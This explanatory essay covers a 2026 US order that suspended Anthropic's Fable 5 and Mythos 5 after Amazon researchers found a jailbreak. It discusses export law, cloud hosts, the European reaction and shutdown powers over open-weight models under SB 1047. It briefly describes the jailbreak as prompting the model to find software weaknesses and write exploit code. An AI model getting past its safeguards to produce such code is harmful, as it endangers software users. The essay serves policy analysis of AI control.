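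Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards that blocked, among other things, requests for help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted partners, who used it to find and repair weaknesses in software.

Two days later, Amazon told officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and hosts its models. The table draws on Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and on Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and later announcements.

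| When (US Eastern Time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 June, evening | Amazon calls administration officials about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 pm | Anthropic receives a letter from the Commerce Department |
| 12 June, about 10 pm | Users have lost access to Fable 5 |
| 26 June | The department lets approved American organisations use Mythos 5 |
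| 30 June | The department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Access to Fable 5 begins to return |

In the phone call that day, officials demanded that Anthropic take the models down, and it did not agree. The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, instead required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Export law counts as a foreign person anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so the requirement covered, for example, a French engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's own office.

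The requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it took the two models offline for Americans too. A ban only on use from foreign countries would have been easier to obey, because a website can estimate a user's country from their internet address, but the address does not show whether somebody in Chicago is Canadian. Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

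### Whether answering a question is an export

The letter was an "is informed" letter, with which the Bureau of Industry and Security can privately tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular export, without first consulting the public. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a provision for interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the Bureau require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The Bureau had never before used these grounds against every foreigner, including Canadians and Britons.

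It is also doubtful that using a model over the internet exports anything. Export law treats the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country, but a user of Fable 5 receives only answers, not the weights or the code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* concludes that calling this a release is a considerable stretch. It notes that the rules on releases inside the country exclude even compiled programs, from which a skilled person can laboriously reconstruct the source code. Treating access as an export also contradicted the Bureau's earlier advice on remote computing.

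The government's best reply is in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), by a law professor who finds the order's legal basis plausible. The export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that contains working attack code might be an export. That would justify controls on some answers, but a ban on all foreign access also depends on the claim that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those answers, and the two sides disagreed about that.

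No court settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The Bureau's November rule also left the question open by requiring licences for chips but not for the computing service. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Bureau's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the June order and that the law did not require them to.

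### Customers in Stockholm

Many customers used Fable 5 through other companies. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered it from data centres in Northern Virginia and Stockholm, according to its launch announcement. Late on 12 June, AWS told customers that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). A Swedish company using a Swedish data centre through AWS therefore lost the model the same night as everyone else. GitHub (2026) suspended it throughout Copilot, its programming assistant.

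Rozenshtein writes that the weights of a model offered through an API never leave the developer's servers. That fits Anthropic's own service, but when AWS offered the model from Stockholm, a copy of the weights was probably stored in Sweden. An American official could not have walked into the data center there. The order worked in Sweden because Anthropic asked AWS to turn the model off and it did. If AWS had refused, the department could have written to it too, since it is also an American company.

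No host had a formal say. Amazon influenced the decision by reporting the jailbreak, not through any power it held as a host. Governments abroad had even less influence. The order did not depend on Sweden's consent. Britain asked the White House for an exemption, and an anonymous source said the answer was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. The EU also took its request to Washington, as The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported, because Anthropic could no longer grant access by itself.

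### The case for the order and against it

The Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to find several weaknesses in software and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, described the result as making a cyber weapon operable. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export law only when it refused. An administration official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026).

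Anthropic answered that the jailbreak was narrow and the weaknesses were minor and already known. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own small Haiku 4.5. Fable 5's filters block many harmless requests on purpose, as a margin of safety. Anthropic argued that the researchers had got into this margin without reaching the dangerous abilities behind it. It added that if one such finding were enough to recall a model used by hundreds of millions of people, no leading developer could release anything.

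Anthropic chose the tests and had a lot of money at stake, but some outside evidence supports its account. Katie Moussouris, who heads the security company Luta Security and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. *The Anthropic episode*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Times report that some of the officials involved later considered the document misleading.

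A better argument for the order than the report itself was that one gap in the filters suggested there might be others, and the filters restricted access to Mythos-level abilities. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two ways to decide when a model needs controls. A government can ask whether the model adds to what an adversary could already do, or it can act whenever a model has a sensitive ability. The second approach covers far more models, but Hoefer takes it seriously because "you can't un-export a capability once it has proliferated". Anthropic had also weakened its own case by describing Mythos as too dangerous to release widely. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the security researcher Peter Girnus, who wrote that "if you describe your product as a munition", a government eventually believes it.

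That argument could justify a short pause while experts checked the filters. It does not explain why the letter contained no details of the danger, or what Anthropic would have to prove to get a licence. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a statutory process based on technical facts. Some observers suspected a grudge, because the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic in March after a dispute over military uses of its models. A grudge is a less complete explanation because the government also sought limits on OpenAI's models. Two weeks after the order, OpenAI agreed to limit its new GPT-5.6 models to approved partners, so officials did not need to send it a letter.

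### How the models came back

The first relaxation covered only Mythos 5. Lutnick's letter of 26 June let approved organisations and their foreign employees use the model without a licence, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies were on the list. The letter also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff, whom the original order had barred from the model although some of them were presumably needed to repair it.

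Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests, which Opus 4.8 then answers. To get the controls lifted, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for present and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these promises or circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The government thus used its power to stop a model to get the developer to change how it runs and modifies that model.

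The Japanese cloud consultancy Classmethod found on 1 July that Claude Fable 5 was listed again in five AWS regions, including Ireland and Tokyo but not Stockholm (*Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock*, 2026).

### The view from Europe

European politicians called the episode proof of an American "kill switch". In *Fable 5 & Mythos 5 Europe's Wake Up Call*, the French AI and Digital Council notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order. The council thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary digital services is unlikely, but considers the risk concrete. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, told Fortune that Europeans had always known they depended on American technology but had never quite felt it (*Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI*, 2026). A European Commission spokesperson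 said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

IAPP's article rejects the phrase "kill switch" and treats the case as a security problem that needed better governance. It is right that the order did not single out Europe, and Americans lost the models too. But a hospital that depends on a model suffers the same interruption whatever the motive. As Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes, the order also cut off security teams in allied countries. Those teams lost a defensive tool even though Washington wanted them to be well defended.

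European governments have their own powers to shut off AI services to their residents, such as Article 93 of the AI Act, but these did not help in June because they cannot make a foreign company keep a service running. A country that wants guaranteed access to a model needs a copy of the weights and enough chips to run it.

### Why the same letter would not stop Company B

The June order worked because Anthropic had kept the weights private, had its head office in the United States and obeyed. None of these conditions holds in the hospital example. Suppose the department sent the same letter to Company A a week after A published its weights. A could delete its download page and close its service, but the modified copy that Company B runs in Malaysia would keep answering doctors' questions. The letter might also lack legal force, because the export rules generally exclude software that is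 already widely published.

The same letter would have worked a week earlier, when A still had the only copies of the weights. Posting weights for anyone to download sends them abroad, so a government's best chance to stop an open-weight model is before release, when there is also the least evidence of how people will use it.

B would be harder to deal with because it is in Singapore, and an American letter would matter to it mainly if it feared losing access to American chips. If B ignored every order, Malaysia could tell Company C to disconnect it, or Washington could put pressure on C through its chip supply, which already makes the host a checkpoint. C could cut B off within minutes, but it might have to cut off everything else B runs there, because it may not know which machines hold the hospital system.

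The stop would last only until B found another host, whereas a detained ship stays where it is. A connection of 10 gigabits a second can copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes, but finding free chips and redirecting customers would take longer.

### California's attempt to require an off switch

In 2024 California's legislature tried to divide these duties between developers and hosts in advance. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training, as well as any copies of the model and its derivatives that the developer controlled. Legislators added the limit to what the developer controlled after open-source developers objected that they could not recall a model once other people had downloaded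 it.

The developer also had to set out in writing the conditions for shutting a model down, and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. The June order shows why the second duty matters, since it took Mythos 5 away from companies using it to protect such infrastructure.

The bill placed separate duties on anyone operating a computing cluster, which it defined as linked machines able to perform at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to check the customer's identity, keep records and be able to promptly shut down the resources the customer was using to train or run models. These duties applied regardless of who had made the model, so a host might have had to stop a copy that its developer could not reach.

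SB 1047 would not have covered Company A's model, which used only 6×10^25 operations. If A had instead used 2×10^26 and spent more than $100 million, it would have needed an off switch for its own copies, but not for B's. B would not have needed one either, because its 4×10^24 operations were far below the 3×10^25 at which the bill treated fine-tuning as making a new covered model. C would also have had no such duty, because the 1,000 H100s it rented to B had about a hundredth of the capacity of a covered cluster. The bill would therefore not have required anyone to be able to stop the version that the hospitals use.

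The bill dealt with open weights mainly before release. It barred developers from making a covered model available if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. That put the duty on A while A could still act, but A would have had to predict what strangers might do with its model.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

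SB 1047 would have required developers to have an off switch but let them decide when to use it, unless the attorney general obtained a court order. In June 2026, Anthropic already had an off switch, and the Commerce Secretary effectively decided when to use it, without a published standard. The table compares how far each party's power to stop a system extends.

| Who | A closed model such as Fable 5 | A's open-weight model, as modified by B |
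|---|---|---|
| Developer | Every copy, though it may need its hosts' help | Its own copies and future releases |
| Modifier | Its own use of a version fine-tuned through the API | The modified version, wherever it runs it |
| Host | Copies on its own machines | Copies on its own machines |
| Developer's home state | Every copy, by ordering the developer | Publication, if it acts in time |
| Modifier's home state | The modifier's use | The modified version, by ordering B |
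| Host's state | Copies in that country | Copies in that country |
| Users' state | Use by its residents | Use by its residents, except those who run their own copy |

Singapore therefore has the most useful authority over the hospital system, although neither the servers nor the patients are there. Its courts can order B to stop running the modified version on every machine B uses.
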